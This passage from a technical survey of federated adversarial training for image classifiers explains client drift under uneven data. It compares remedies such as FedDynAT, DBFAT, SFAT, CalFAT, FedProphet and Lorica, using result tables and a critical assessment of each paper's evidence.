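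With five clients, 10,000 images each, one local epoch and 800 rounds, training takes 800 × 5 × 1 × 10,000 × 7.7 ≈ 308 million units. A central run of 800 epochs on the same 50,000 images would take the same number, because K × n is the size of the whole dataset. Each client does a fifth of the work, about 62 million units, on its own hardware and at its own expense. The clients work at the same time, but the server has to wait for the slowest, and some devices can't run the search at all.

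The total may even rise, because adversarial training can need more rounds. With uneven data and one local epoch, Shah and colleagues' network converged within 300 rounds of ordinary federated training but needed about 800 rounds of adversarial training. Computation therefore rose about 20-fold (2.7 × 7.7). Adversarial training on one machine can also need more epochs, so federation may not cause all of the extra rounds.

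### How attacks push the clients apart

For example, a classifier might compute the score wx + b from one input x and output "yes" when the score is positive. Client A has only "yes" examples, all at x = 1, and client B has only "no" examples, all at x = −1. The shared model starts with w = 1 and b = 0, which classifies both clients' examples correctly. An attacker can move x by 0.5, so the worst perturbation moves A's examples to 0.5 and B's to −0.5.

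Each client makes five updates with the usual logistic loss and a learning rate of 1. The last column shows five updates on one machine that holds both kinds of example.

| Training | Client A | Client B | Average | One machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | w = 1.77, b = 0.77 | w = 1.77, b = −0.77 | w = 1.77, b = 0 | w = 1.97, b = 0 |
| With attacks | w = 1.59, b = 1.18 | w = 1.59, b = −1.18 | w = 1.59, b = 0 | w = 1.84, b = 0 |

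Raising w lowers the loss on both classes, while raising b lowers it on "yes" examples and increases it on "no" examples. Client A has only "yes" examples, so it raises b as well. The attack halves the size of x, and with it the effect of w on the score, which makes raising b the easier way to lower the loss. The two values of b end up 2.35 apart with attacks and 1.53 apart without them.

Client A's model has also lost its robustness on the class missing from A's data. If an attacker moves one of B's examples to −0.5, A's model scores it 1.18 − 0.79 ≈ 0.38, a "yes". Before A's local training, the shared model correctly scored it −0.5, a "no".

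Averaging brings b back to zero here because the clients mirror each other, but their opposing moves waste part of the round. With attacks, w rises by only 70% as much as it would on one machine, compared with 79% without attacks. In a deep network, the opposing changes don't cancel as neatly. Each client also searches for attacks against its own model, and Shah and colleagues point out that the resulting adversarial examples can become increasingly specific to the local model and data.

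Researchers call the divergence of the local models client drift, and several groups have measured it:

- Shah and colleagues compared how two clients' networks responded to the same images, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 local epochs, the networks were generally less alike after adversarial training than after ordinary training, especially in the later layers.
- Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, measured the distance between each client's weights and the average. It grew as the attacks used in training became stronger.
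- Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, gave every client the same well-trained model and one epoch of local adversarial training. With an existing training method, the clients did well on their common classes, but accuracy on rare classes could fall to zero.

### The gap to central training

Zizzo and colleagues began with an easy case, in which they divided each dataset equally among 51 clients and all the clients took part in every round. They trained on batches in which half the images were adversarial, and tested the models with PGD.

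| Dataset | Central, clean | Federated, clean | Central, robust | Federated, robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 99.1% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.3% | 88.7% | 80.4% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 70.3% | 38.6% | 35.6% |

Robust accuracy fell by two or three points on two of the datasets and by 11 on the third. Training was much harder on the handwriting of 3,500 people, where each client had one person's characters and only three clients took part in each round. Training failed to converge when half or all of the examples were adversarial from the start. The researchers got it to work by using 10% adversarial examples for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the next 2,300.

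The resulting model had a clean accuracy of 72.3% and a robust accuracy of 33.7%, compared with 82.1% and 37.2% for central training. Central training also needed a gentle start, so uneven data can't be the only cause of the instability. The robust accuracies are uncertain, because they dropped by another 10–20% for every model trained on this dataset when Zizzo and colleagues used 100 PGD steps and 40 random starts. They couldn't explain why the drop was so large.

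These experiments varied the dataset and the number of active clients as well as the evenness of the data. Shah and colleagues isolated the effect of uneven data by dividing the same images among five clients in two ways. In the even split, every client had a similar mix of classes. In the uneven split of CIFAR-10, each client had 92% of the images from two classes and 2% of the images from each of the other eight. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD.

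| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | Handwritten characters, small network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Central | 75% / 42% | 75% / 44% | 84.5% / 72% |
| Federated, even split | 74.5% / 42% | 75% / 44% | 84% / 72% |
| Federated, uneven split | 67% / 36% | 68.5% / 36% | 84% / 58% |

Federation itself made almost no difference here, but uneven data reduced robust accuracy by 6 to 14 points. Shah and colleagues' results don't support their claim that uneven data hurt clean accuracy much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. For Network-in-Network, for example, clean accuracy fell from 87% to 78.5% in ordinary training, slightly more than in adversarial training.

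### FedDynAT: fewer local epochs as training proceeds

The number of local epochs affects both drift and communication. With one local epoch per round, Shah and colleagues' network reached its best accuracy but needed 800 rounds. With five or 20, robust accuracy rose much faster at first but fell in the later rounds. The researchers cite earlier evidence that the final model's robustness depends mainly on the adversarial examples found late in training, when drift does the most harm.

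Their method, FedDynAT, therefore starts with many local epochs and reduces the number:

E_t = E₀ · γ^⌊t/F⌋

Here t is the round, E₀ is the starting number of epochs, γ is the decay factor and F is the number of rounds between reductions. In one experiment, E₀ was 50, γ was 0.5 and F was 5, so clients trained for 50 epochs in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, and so on.

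FedDynAT also adds a penalty from an earlier method, FedCurv, to each client's loss. For client k, the penalty is

λ · Σ over other clients j of Σ over weights i of F_ji · (θ_i − θ_ji)²

where θ_i is a weight in client k's model and θ_ji is the same weight in client j's model at the end of the previous round. F_ji comes from the Fisher information and estimates how strongly client j's predictions depend on that weight. A client can therefore move a weight freely if the others hardly depend on it, but pays for changing one that matters to them. The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty.

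The next table shows the effect of each part when five clients train Network-in-Network on the uneven split of CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD.

| Method | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Federated averaging with attacks | 67.1% / 27.8% | 64.9% / 35.0% |
| With the FedCurv penalty | 66.6% / 31.0% | 65.8% / 35.2% |
| With fewer epochs over time | 66.5% / 34.8% | 66.8% / 35.0% |
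| With both (FedDynAT) | 66.6% / 35.3% | 66.8% / 35.9% |

Most of the benefit at 50 rounds comes from the schedule. The comparison also makes plain averaging look worse than it needs to, because the researchers tried one, five and 20 local epochs and reported the run with the best clean accuracy. At 50 rounds, that was the 20-epoch run, which drift affects most. By 100 rounds, FedDynAT's lead in robust accuracy had shrunk to less than a percentage point.

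FedDynAT's main advantage is needing fewer rounds. It reached nearly the same accuracy in 100 rounds as plain averaging with one local epoch reached in 800. Its robust accuracy remained below the 42% that central training achieved.

Computation falls much less than communication. If clients used the schedule above for 100 rounds, rounding up to whole epochs, they would run 575 local epochs instead of 800, or 28% fewer. The penalty doubles each client's upload per round because F has one entry for every weight, so a client would upload the equivalent of 200 models instead of 800.

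### DBFAT: local reweighting and a global reference

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, changed the loss that each client uses. Their method, DBFAT, gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary and uses the shared model as a reference for clean accuracy. The loss for one example is

ρ · CE(f_local(x′), y) + β · KL(f_local(x′), f_global(x))

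where x′ is the adversarial example and CE is the usual classification loss. The second term penalises differences between the local model's output on the altered image and the shared model's output on the clean one. It resembles the second term of TRADES, but TRADES compares both images using the same model. The shared model has learned from every client, so it can remind a client about classes that are rare in its own data. The factor β controls how much this term counts.

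The weight ρ depends on d, the number of PGD steps it takes to make the model misclassify the image:

ρ_i = 1 − d_i / (sum of d over the batch)

In a batch of three images that take one, two and seven steps, the weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. In a realistic batch, the weights are nearly equal. If 64 images take five steps on average, one that takes a single step gets a weight of 0.997 and one that takes ten gets 0.969. Removing the reweighting still reduced average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 27.8% to 25.9% and clean accuracy from 52.2% to 48.4%. The code may scale the weights differently from the published formula, or other differences between the runs may explain part of the drop.

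The experiments used 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, with five local epochs. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 unevenly using a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5, which gives each client a random share of each class. A small parameter gives most of a class to a few clients, while a large one makes the shares nearly equal. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, and all methods use federated averaging.

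| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD training | 15.3% | 8.6% | 14.4% | 10.3% |
| TRADES | 46.3% | 17.9% | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| AVMixup | 48.2% | 19.4% | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| DBFAT | 52.2% | 21.2% | 22.5% | 14.0% |

AVMixup, an existing method that trains on mixtures of clean and altered images, is the fairest comparison on CIFAR-10. DBFAT's robust accuracy was 1.8 points higher than AVMixup's there, and 0.7 points higher than the best alternative's on Tiny-ImageNet. DBFAT's much larger lead over PGD training is doubtful, because PGD training's clean accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 was 15.3% in that comparison but 46.8% in another of the paper's tests.

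Clients using DBFAT share only their model weights. The extra forward pass through the shared model adds about 4% to the computation when the attack uses ten steps. Each client also has to keep a second copy of the model in memory.

### SFAT: changing how the server weights clients

Zhu and colleagues left the clients' training as it was and changed the averaging. They reasoned that a client with a high adversarial loss is likely to have drifted furthest, so their method, SFAT, gives more weight to the clients with the lowest loss. The server minimises

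(1 + α) · Σ over low-loss clients of (N_k/N) · L_k + (1 − α) · Σ over the others of (N_k/N) · L_k

where L_k is client k's average adversarial loss, N_k is its number of examples, N is the total number and α is between 0 and 1. At most half of the clients can be in the low-loss group. The result is never larger than the ordinary adversarial loss, because the high losses shrink by more than the low ones grow. The researchers describe this as relaxing the objective.

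The change is small in practice. Suppose there are five clients of equal size, α is 1/11 and one client is in the low-loss group. That client gets 1.2 times the weight of each of the others. It makes up 23.1% of the average instead of 20%, and the others make up 19.2% each.

Zhu and colleagues divided the classes as Shah did and combined SFAT with three kinds of federated training. FedProx penalises local weights for moving away from the shared model, and Scaffold corrects each client's updates for the skew caused by its own data. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

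| Method | CIFAR-10, standard weights | CIFAR-10, SFAT | CIFAR-100, standard weights | CIFAR-100, SFAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Federated averaging | 58.13% / 29.17% | 63.36% / 31.66% | 34.63% / 12.23% | 35.65% / 12.45% |
| FedProx | 59.95% / 30.11% | 62.04% / 31.83% | 31.93% / 12.01% | 34.87% / 12.44% |
| Scaffold | 61.44% / 31.03% | 63.16% / 33.32% | 39.98% / 15.29% | 44.13% / 15.80% |

SFAT improved both measures in every row. On CIFAR-100, however, it added at most half a point of robust accuracy, while choosing Scaffold over plain averaging added about three points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, SFAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.6% to 68.9% with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, with anywhere from 10 to 50 clients, it improved accuracy against twenty-step PGD by 1.4 to 3 points.

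SFAT could neglect clients with difficult data, since their losses count for less. In one experiment, though, the client with the highest weight kept changing, so the method didn't favour the same client throughout. When Zhu and colleagues gave more weight to high-loss clients instead, accuracy fell. Applying SFAT's weights to ordinary federated training also reduced accuracy, which supports their view that the method corrects a problem caused by the attack search. Their convergence theorem provides less support, because it assumes a strongly convex loss and doesn't show that SFAT always converges faster than plain averaging.

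Each client has to send its adversarial loss along with its weights. This adds only one number to the upload, but the server can use it to see how well the model fits that client's data.

### CalFAT: correcting for missing classes

CalFAT deals with uneven classes directly. A client's data teach its model two things: what each class looks like, and how common it is at that client. Clients can agree about what a cat looks like even if one has thousands of cats and another has ten. Chen and colleagues therefore put the class frequencies into the loss by hand, so that the network doesn't have to learn them:

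loss = −log softmax_y( f(x′) + log π )

where f(x′) is the list of the network's scores for each class and softmax_y turns these into a probability for the correct class y. π is the list of the client's class frequencies, plus a small constant δ so that no frequency is zero. The client adds log π only during training. For a rare class, log π is strongly negative, so the network has to produce a higher score of its own to get the same loss. The attack search uses the same correction.

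In the two-client example, client A has only "yes" examples. If δ were 0.01, the correction would add log(1.01/0.01) ≈ 4.6 to the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores. A's loss would start close to zero, and its first update of b would shrink from 0.38 to 0.006. This would nearly eliminate the drift, but the update of w would shrink by the same factor, so A would contribute almost nothing useful. The correction works best when clients have at least some examples of several classes.

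Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, differences between the local models disappear under the corrected loss but remain under the usual one. The proof assumes that images of a given class have the same distribution at every client. This would be false for hospitals with different scanners, or for the 3,500 people with different handwriting in Zizzo and colleagues' test.

The next table uses a highly uneven Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.1. "Mixed training" is Zizzo and colleagues' method of training on both clean and adversarial examples.

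| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Against 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 47.0% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10, mixed training | 53.4% | 26.3% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CalFAT | 64.7% | 31.1% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 34.0% | 14.7% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100, mixed training | 34.4% | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100, CalFAT | 44.6% | 15.2% | 11.5% |

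On CIFAR-10, CalFAT beat PGD training by almost 18 points in clean accuracy and by more than four in accuracy against PGD attacks, but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack, a stronger test. On SVHN, its clean accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 58.4% for the best alternative, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was less than a point higher. CalFAT is good at restoring lost clean accuracy, but the evidence that it makes models more robust is weak.

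The correction can also improve other methods. Adding it to federated TRADES raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.1% to 63.1% and accuracy against PGD from 26.3% to 30.3%. Clients need to share only their weights, because each calculates π from its own class counts and keeps it. Having more clients still hurts accuracy. With 100 clients, CalFAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 41.2%.

### EFAT: attacks made with other clients' models

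Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*, let clients train on each other's attacks. Their method, EFAT, needs a labelled public dataset. The server trains a starting model on it and gives each client a portion, typically 5% or 10%. Each client then:

1. searches for adversarial examples among its public images, using its own local model;
2. exchanges these examples with the other clients;
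3. trains on its private data, its own altered public images and those it has received.

Each client keeps its private images and, as the loss is written, doesn't run an attack search on them. How much searching each client does therefore depends on the size of the public portion. With five clients, all five can use the result of each search. Sharing these results requires clients to send altered images as well as weights.

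EFAT aims to defend against transfer attacks, in which the attacker finds adversarial examples on another model and hopes they also fool the target. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that, with evenly divided data, ordinary federated models were roughly 88–98% accurate on clean inputs but often less than 1% accurate under transfer attacks. The attacks were slightly less effective with uneven data, where the attacker's model differed more from the target.

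Luo and colleagues tested EFAT with five collections of digits that look quite different from one another. Four served as clients' data, and the attacker trained a model on the fifth. When the attacker used computer-generated digits, average accuracy under attack rose from 61.8% with ordinary federated adversarial training to 85.8% with EFAT. Most of this gain came from sharing public data, since clients that trained on the unaltered public images reached 78.1%.

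On CIFAR-10, the altered images mattered more. With five clients, a budget of 16/255 and a 10% portion of public data, EFAT raised accuracy against transferred twenty-step PGD from 59.8% to 68.4% on the most uneven split. Training on unaltered public images gave only 42.2%. But EFAT and ordinary federated adversarial training each did about as well on the uneven splits as on the even ones. Because uneven data did little apparent harm in this experiment, the results don't show that EFAT solves that problem.

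These accuracies look high because the attacker had no access to the target's gradients. Luo and colleagues argue that attackers don't normally know a model's weights. That assumption is risky in federated training because the server sends the weights to every client. Anyone who controls one client can run PGD directly on the model, and the researchers didn't test that attack.

### Sharing part of the training data

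A more direct remedy is to give every client some data from all classes. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 so that each client had only two classes. Clean accuracy was 26.7%, compared with 66.2% under an even split, and robust accuracy was about 25%, compared with 51.5%. With 40% data sharing, clean accuracy rose to 70.1% and robust accuracy to 54.8%.

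The direction of the effect is plausible, but the exact figures are hard to trust. *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports 57.8% clean accuracy on the two-class split, compared with 26.7% in the later paper. Their method also adds random noise to the test images, which can make an attack look weaker than it is.

The 2025 paper reports that data sharing improves robust accuracy by 43.3% over CalFAT, a relative gain from about 35% to 50.2%. The CalFAT figures exactly match those in Chen and colleagues' table for single-step FGSM, so they probably come from that table and not from a new run on the same split. Data sharing also removes part of the reason for using federated training, unless the shared images come from a public source.

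### Why the remedies can't be ranked

Every remedy did better than plain federated adversarial training in its developers' tests, but those tests differ in network, client split, number of rounds and attack. The next table shows the size of the problem with baseline results from four of the papers, all for ordinary federated PGD training on uneven CIFAR-10.

| Source | Client split | Clean accuracy | Against PGD | Under AutoAttack |
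|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shah and colleagues | Five clients, two main classes each | 67% | 36% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Main classes for each client | 58.1% | 32.6% | 29.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Dirichlet, 0.1 | 47.0% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues (DBFAT) | 100 clients, Dirichlet | 15.3% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

The first PGD result is for Network-in-Network with that paper's ten-step attack settings, and the others are for 20 steps. Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of the same basic method varies by about 20 points across papers. The remedies improve on it by less than that, with gains of 0.4 points for CalFAT, 2.5 for SFAT and 12.6 for DBFAT, which started from the doubtful 8.6%. DBFAT's 21.2% under AutoAttack is lower than the 29.2% that Zhu and colleagues got without any remedy, but this is almost no evidence of which method is better.

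Pan and Yao's benchmark gives single-machine methods a common test, but the federated remedies seem to lack one. A fair comparison would use the same network, data split and total number of local epochs for each remedy, test them all with AutoAttack, and include the work of tuning. FedDynAT's λ ranged from 0.01 to 5 even with only two clients, and DBFAT's β had to change between datasets. Zizzo and colleagues point out that developers can't always search carefully for such settings in a federation, because they can't easily access the data. Each extra trial would also make the clients repeat the search for adversarial examples.

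The largest tests in these papers use small images, such as Tiny-ImageNet or 12 classes of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. These tests are far smaller in scale than AdvXL, and they do not show whether any of the remedies would still help with much larger networks and datasets.

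## Federated adversarial training on small devices and with large pre-trained models

The remedies for uneven data require every client to hold the whole network in memory and search for attacks against it. Many clients, such as phones and sensors, have too little memory and processing power to do this, especially since adversarial training works best with large networks. Some methods let a client train one part of the network at a time, and others have only the more powerful clients search for attacks. With a large pre-trained model, clients can also keep the existing weights fixed and train a small set of added ones.

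### What a smaller network gives up

The simplest solution is to use a network small enough for every client. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy this loses with 100 clients, ten of them training in each round. About 80% of each client's images came from a fifth of the classes. The clients trained with ten-step PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the researchers tested the models with twenty-step PGD.

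On CIFAR-10, a large network reached 79.74% clean accuracy and 56.76% robust accuracy. A small network that needed a fifth of the memory reached 66.57% and 54.33%, a drop of 13 points in clean accuracy but only 2.4 in robust accuracy. Both drops were larger on Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 classes, where clean accuracy fell from 46.6% to 25.6% and robust accuracy from 19.8% to 13.5%.

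Clients can also train a slice of the large network, made up of some of the neurons in every layer, and the server combines the slices. With FedRolex, which works this way, the large network was little better than the small one on CIFAR-10, at 67.1% and 54.1%. On Caltech-256 its robust accuracy was lower, at 11.8%. Each client searches for attacks against its own slice, and the full network may not resist attacks even if the slice does.

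### Why swapping memory is slow

A device can train a network that doesn't fit in its memory by keeping part of it in storage and moving pieces in and out. Training VGG16, the large CIFAR-10 network, with a batch of 64 images takes 302 MB of memory for the weights, gradients, optimiser state and intermediate results used in the backward pass.

Suppose a device has 60 MB free and its storage transfers 1.5 GB per second, the speed Tang and colleagues list for the Jetson TX2, a small embedded computer. Moving the 242 MB that doesn't fit takes 0.16 seconds. If this happens once on every pass through the network, transfers take about 0.3 seconds in an ordinary training step, which has two passes, and about 3.5 seconds in a step with a ten-step attack search, which has 22. The arithmetic for the longer step would take well under a second at the TX2's full speed.

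This is a rough estimate. Attack steps don't need gradients for the weights, so the device has less data to move, but the software that manages each transfer adds its own delays. In any case, the device has to repeat the transfers at every attack step, so a shortage of memory slows training much more when the search is longer.

### Attacking a block in the middle of the network

*FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids swapping by cutting the network into consecutive blocks. *FedProphet* (MLSys 2025) develops the same idea. A client loads one block and attaches a small output layer that predicts the class from the block's output. The client uses the loss on this prediction to train the block without the rest of the network.

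The first block takes in an image, so the client can attack its pixels as usual. A later block takes in features, the numbers that the previous block produces. The client runs the image forward through the earlier blocks and then uses PGD to look for the most harmful change to the features:

max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_(m−1) of l_m(z_(m−1) + δ, y)

Here z_(m−1) stands for the features entering block m, l_m is the loss from that block's output layer, and ε_(m−1) limits how much the attack can change those features. Each attack step runs forward and backward through only one block.

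The right feature budget isn't obvious, because 8/255 limits pixel changes and has no direct meaning for features. If the budget is too small, the block never trains on feature changes as large as those a pixel attack can cause. If it is too large, accuracy drops and training may diverge.

### What links robust blocks to a robust network

In principle, the budgets for each block can be combined to limit the loss of the whole network. Suppose that no allowed change to the pixels can move the first block's output by more than 0.5, and that no change of up to 0.5 in the second block's input can raise its loss by more than 0.2. Then no allowed change to the pixels can raise the loss of the two-block network by more than 0.2. The same argument applies to any number of blocks.

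For this to work, each block has to limit how far an attack can move its output, and a low loss under attack isn't enough to ensure that. The small output layer may not use some features. An attack could change those features greatly without affecting the block's own loss, and the next block might rely on them.

FedProphet therefore adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖z_m‖² to the loss, where z_m is the block's output. The penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, so a large movement of the output can't go unnoticed. If the attack raises the loss by at most c, the movement is at most

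g/μ + √(2c/μ + g²/μ²)

where g is the size of the loss gradient at the block's output. FADE uses the same formula but assumes that the output layer provides enough curvature by itself, which isn't true for the features it ignores.

With g = 0.1, c = 0.2 and μ = 1, the output can move by at most 0.74. But the main experiments used μ = 0.00001, which raises the limit to about 20,000 for the same g and c. The output layer adds some curvature, but with ten classes it can do so in at most nine of the output's thousands of directions. Tang and colleagues found that μ values of 0.0001 or more disrupted training, so a much larger μ isn't practical. They also used smaller feature budgets than the chain requires. The theorem explains the design, but the evidence that the trained networks are robust comes from attacking them.

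### FADE: a random block each round

In FADE, each client divides the network into blocks that fit its memory and trains one block, chosen at random, in each round. The server averages each layer over the clients that trained it. A powerful client can train the whole network while a weak one trains a quarter of it.

The tests used 100 clients with uneven data, and only 20% could run adversarial training on the whole network. The table shows the results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured against ten-step PGD.

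| What the other 80% of clients did | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training on the whole network (no memory limit) | 64.7% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training on the whole network | 74.8% | 19.2% |
| FADE with two blocks | 65.4% | 32.2% |
| FADE with four blocks | 63.2% | 29.3% |

When only a fifth of the clients searched for attacks, robust accuracy fell by 14 points. FADE with two blocks recovered nearly all of that loss, and smaller blocks did slightly worse.

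Tang and colleagues report that splitting a model into two blocks reduces memory by more than 40%, and splitting it into four by more than 70%. But they count only the parameters a client loads, which can greatly understate the memory that training needs. In FedProphet's division of VGG16, the first block has about 39,000 weights, which take up less than half a megabyte even with their gradients and optimiser state. Training that block needs 55.8 MB, almost all of it for intermediate results.

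The reported 50% to 75% saving in computation may not hold for the whole training run. A client that trains half or a quarter of the network in a round does about half or a quarter of the work, but each block then gets fewer updates.

### FedProphet: one block after another

In FedProphet, the clients train the first block until it stops improving, freeze it, and move on to the next. The server bases each new block's feature budget on how much attacks changed the previous block's output. As training proceeds, the server tracks the ratio of clean to robust accuracy. It raises the budget if the ratio is more than 5% higher than it was for the previous block, and lowers it if the ratio is more than 5% lower.

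This adjustment matters most on Caltech-256. Without it, clean accuracy rose from 45.0% to 60.0%, but robust accuracy fell from 19.7% to 10.8%.

A client with spare memory trains the current block together with some of the later ones, provided this takes no more time than the slowest device needs for one block. Including the later blocks brings the client's loss closer to that of the complete network. The next table shows how much FedProphet depends on these stronger clients. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy against twenty-step PGD.

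| Training | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole large network | 79.7% / 56.8% | 46.6% / 19.8% |
| FedProphet, devices drawn with equal probability | 77.8% / 59.2% | 45.0% / 19.7% |
| FedProphet, more of the weak devices | 76.5% / 59.5% | 43.4% / 14.9% |
| FedProphet, one block for every client | 71.7% / 57.2% | 14.7% / 7.9% |
| Whole small network | 66.6% / 54.3% | 25.6% / 13.5% |

On CIFAR-10, FedProphet lost two or three points of clean accuracy and gained about as much robust accuracy. When more of the devices were weak, its robust accuracy on Caltech-256 was almost five points lower than that of whole-network training, although Tang and colleagues describe its results as comparable or better in every setting. When every client could train only one block, the large network did worse on Caltech-256 than the small one, so a federation of only weak devices might do better with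 a small network.

FedProphet's memory figures are more convincing than FADE's because they include intermediate results. FedProphet splits VGG16 and ResNet-34, the large Caltech-256 network, into seven blocks each. The largest block needs 59 MB for VGG16 and 222 MB for ResNet-34, about 80% less than the 302 MB and 1,130 MB needed to train the whole networks.

FedProphet trained 2.4 and 1.9 times faster on CIFAR-10 than whole-network training with swapping, and 10.8 and 7.7 times faster on Caltech-256. In the best case, training took about ten hours instead of 108. These times include computation and storage access but not communication. Whole-network training had 500 rounds in total, while FedProphet allows up to 500 for each of its seven blocks. A block can finish early, and clients send less data per round because they upload only the blocks they have trained, but a slow connection could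 still cancel out some of the time saved.

### FedRBN: borrowing robustness from stronger clients

Weak clients can skip the attack search if they can benefit from the searches of stronger ones. In *Federated Robustness Propagation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021) transfer this benefit through batch normalisation, a common component of image networks. A batch-normalisation layer rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance, which it records during training.

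Adversarial images produce different means and variances from clean ones, even when the images look the same to a person. The method, called FedRBN, therefore has each strong client record two sets of statistics, one for each kind of image. A weak client records only the clean set. The server estimates the weak client's adversarial set by averaging the strong clients' adversarial sets, giving most of the weight to clients whose clean statistics are similar to the weak client's.

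The weak client then trains on each clean image twice, once with its own statistics and once with the borrowed ones, which it keeps fixed. This roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training but needs no attack steps.

Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN with 50 clients whose digits came from five collections. Robust accuracy was 62.0% when every client used seven-step adversarial training. When only 20% of clients did, accuracy fell to 55.8%, but training needed only about 40% of the computation. Under AutoAttack, FedRBN reached 48.3%, compared with 32.9% for federated averaging when only some clients used adversarial training. On DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches, paintings and other kinds of picture, FedRBN's robust accuracy fell from 35.7% when every client used adversarial training to 28.1% when 20% did.

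FedRBN saves computation on weak clients but little memory, since they still train the whole network. It also needs enough strong clients. In FADE's tests on CIFAR-10, with 20% strong clients and a separate model for each client, FedRBN's robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 57.3% when every client searched for adversarial examples. In FedProphet's tests, where most clients lacked the resources for this search, its robust accuracy was 42.9% on CIFAR-10 and 3.1% on Caltech-256, and the Caltech-256 figure fell to zero under AutoAttack.

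The comparison with FedProphet is somewhat unfair to FedRBN. Hong and colleagues designed FedRBN for clients whose images differ in appearance, while the clients in FedProphet's experiments had different mixes of classes. But developers often can't choose how their clients' data will differ.

### Added weight matrices

Sending all the weights of a large pre-trained model in every round takes too long. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 768-by-768 matrix, which has 589,824 weights, the correction is the product of a 768-by-4 matrix and a 4-by-768 matrix, which together have 6,144 weights. A variant called LoRA-FA also freezes the first of the two small matrices, which leaves 3,072 weights to train and send.

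*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses LoRA-FA for federated adversarial training of vision transformers. An earlier version, presented at a security conference in 2025 under the name Sylva, used ordinary LoRA and had no defence of its own against clients that send malicious updates, so results for Sylva don't apply to Lorica.

Training has two phases. In the first, each client runs PGD on its own images and updates the LoRA-FA weights and its classifier, the final layer that chooses a class. It sends only the LoRA-FA weights and keeps its classifier, so the shared part learns features that resist attack while the classifier fits the client's own mix of classes. The server gives more weight to clients whose updates are close to those of other clients. It also groups similar clients and produces an extra model for each group. A penalty in each client's loss keeps the client's model close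 to a mixture of the shared model and its group's model.

In the second phase, each client trains a few layers on unaltered images to regain clean accuracy. It chooses layers that should improve accuracy on these images without losing much robustness.

### Lorica's accuracy claims

Qi and colleagues report improvements of up to 55.0% in clean accuracy and 35.3% in robustness. These are relative gains over the weakest method in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The table gives the underlying accuracies for ViT-B, averaged over 15 clients.

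| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Federated averaging with PGD training | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| DBFAT | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| FedProx with Gen-AF | 54.7% | 46.2% |
| Sylva | 59.0% | 55.0% |
| Lorica | 60.8% | 57.5% |

Gen-AF is an existing method for adversarial fine-tuning of pre-trained models, and its FedProx version was the strongest of the earlier methods compared here. Lorica's accuracy was six points higher than that version's on clean inputs and 11 points higher under PGD attack. Its gains over Sylva were about two points on each measure.

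In the first row, the model is more accurate under attack than on clean images. A proper attack can't raise accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so either the attack was too weak or the two figures come from different images. The same thing happens on the other three datasets, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy against PGD is twice the clean accuracy. Without results under AutoAttack, Lorica's robust accuracies are hard to compare with those of other papers.

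Lorica's clean accuracies are also low for a pre-trained model. FedProphet reached 77.8% on CIFAR-10 with a much smaller model, VGG16, even though its clients had more uneven data than those in Lorica's main test, which used a fairly even Dirichlet split with a parameter of 10.

### What LoRA saves

The saving in communication is easier to check. Full training of ViT-L, the largest model tested, updates 292 million weights, while LoRA-FA updates only 1.15 million. On a computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card, sending an update took 47.6 seconds for full training and 0.7 seconds for Lorica, which is the basis for the claimed 68-fold improvement. For the smallest transformer, the time fell only from 1.3 seconds to 0.5.

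Those tests used a fast local network. At four bytes per weight, a full ViT-L update is 1.17 GB and a LoRA-FA update is 4.6 MB. Over a mobile connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, the full update would take about 16 minutes and the LoRA-FA update about four seconds.

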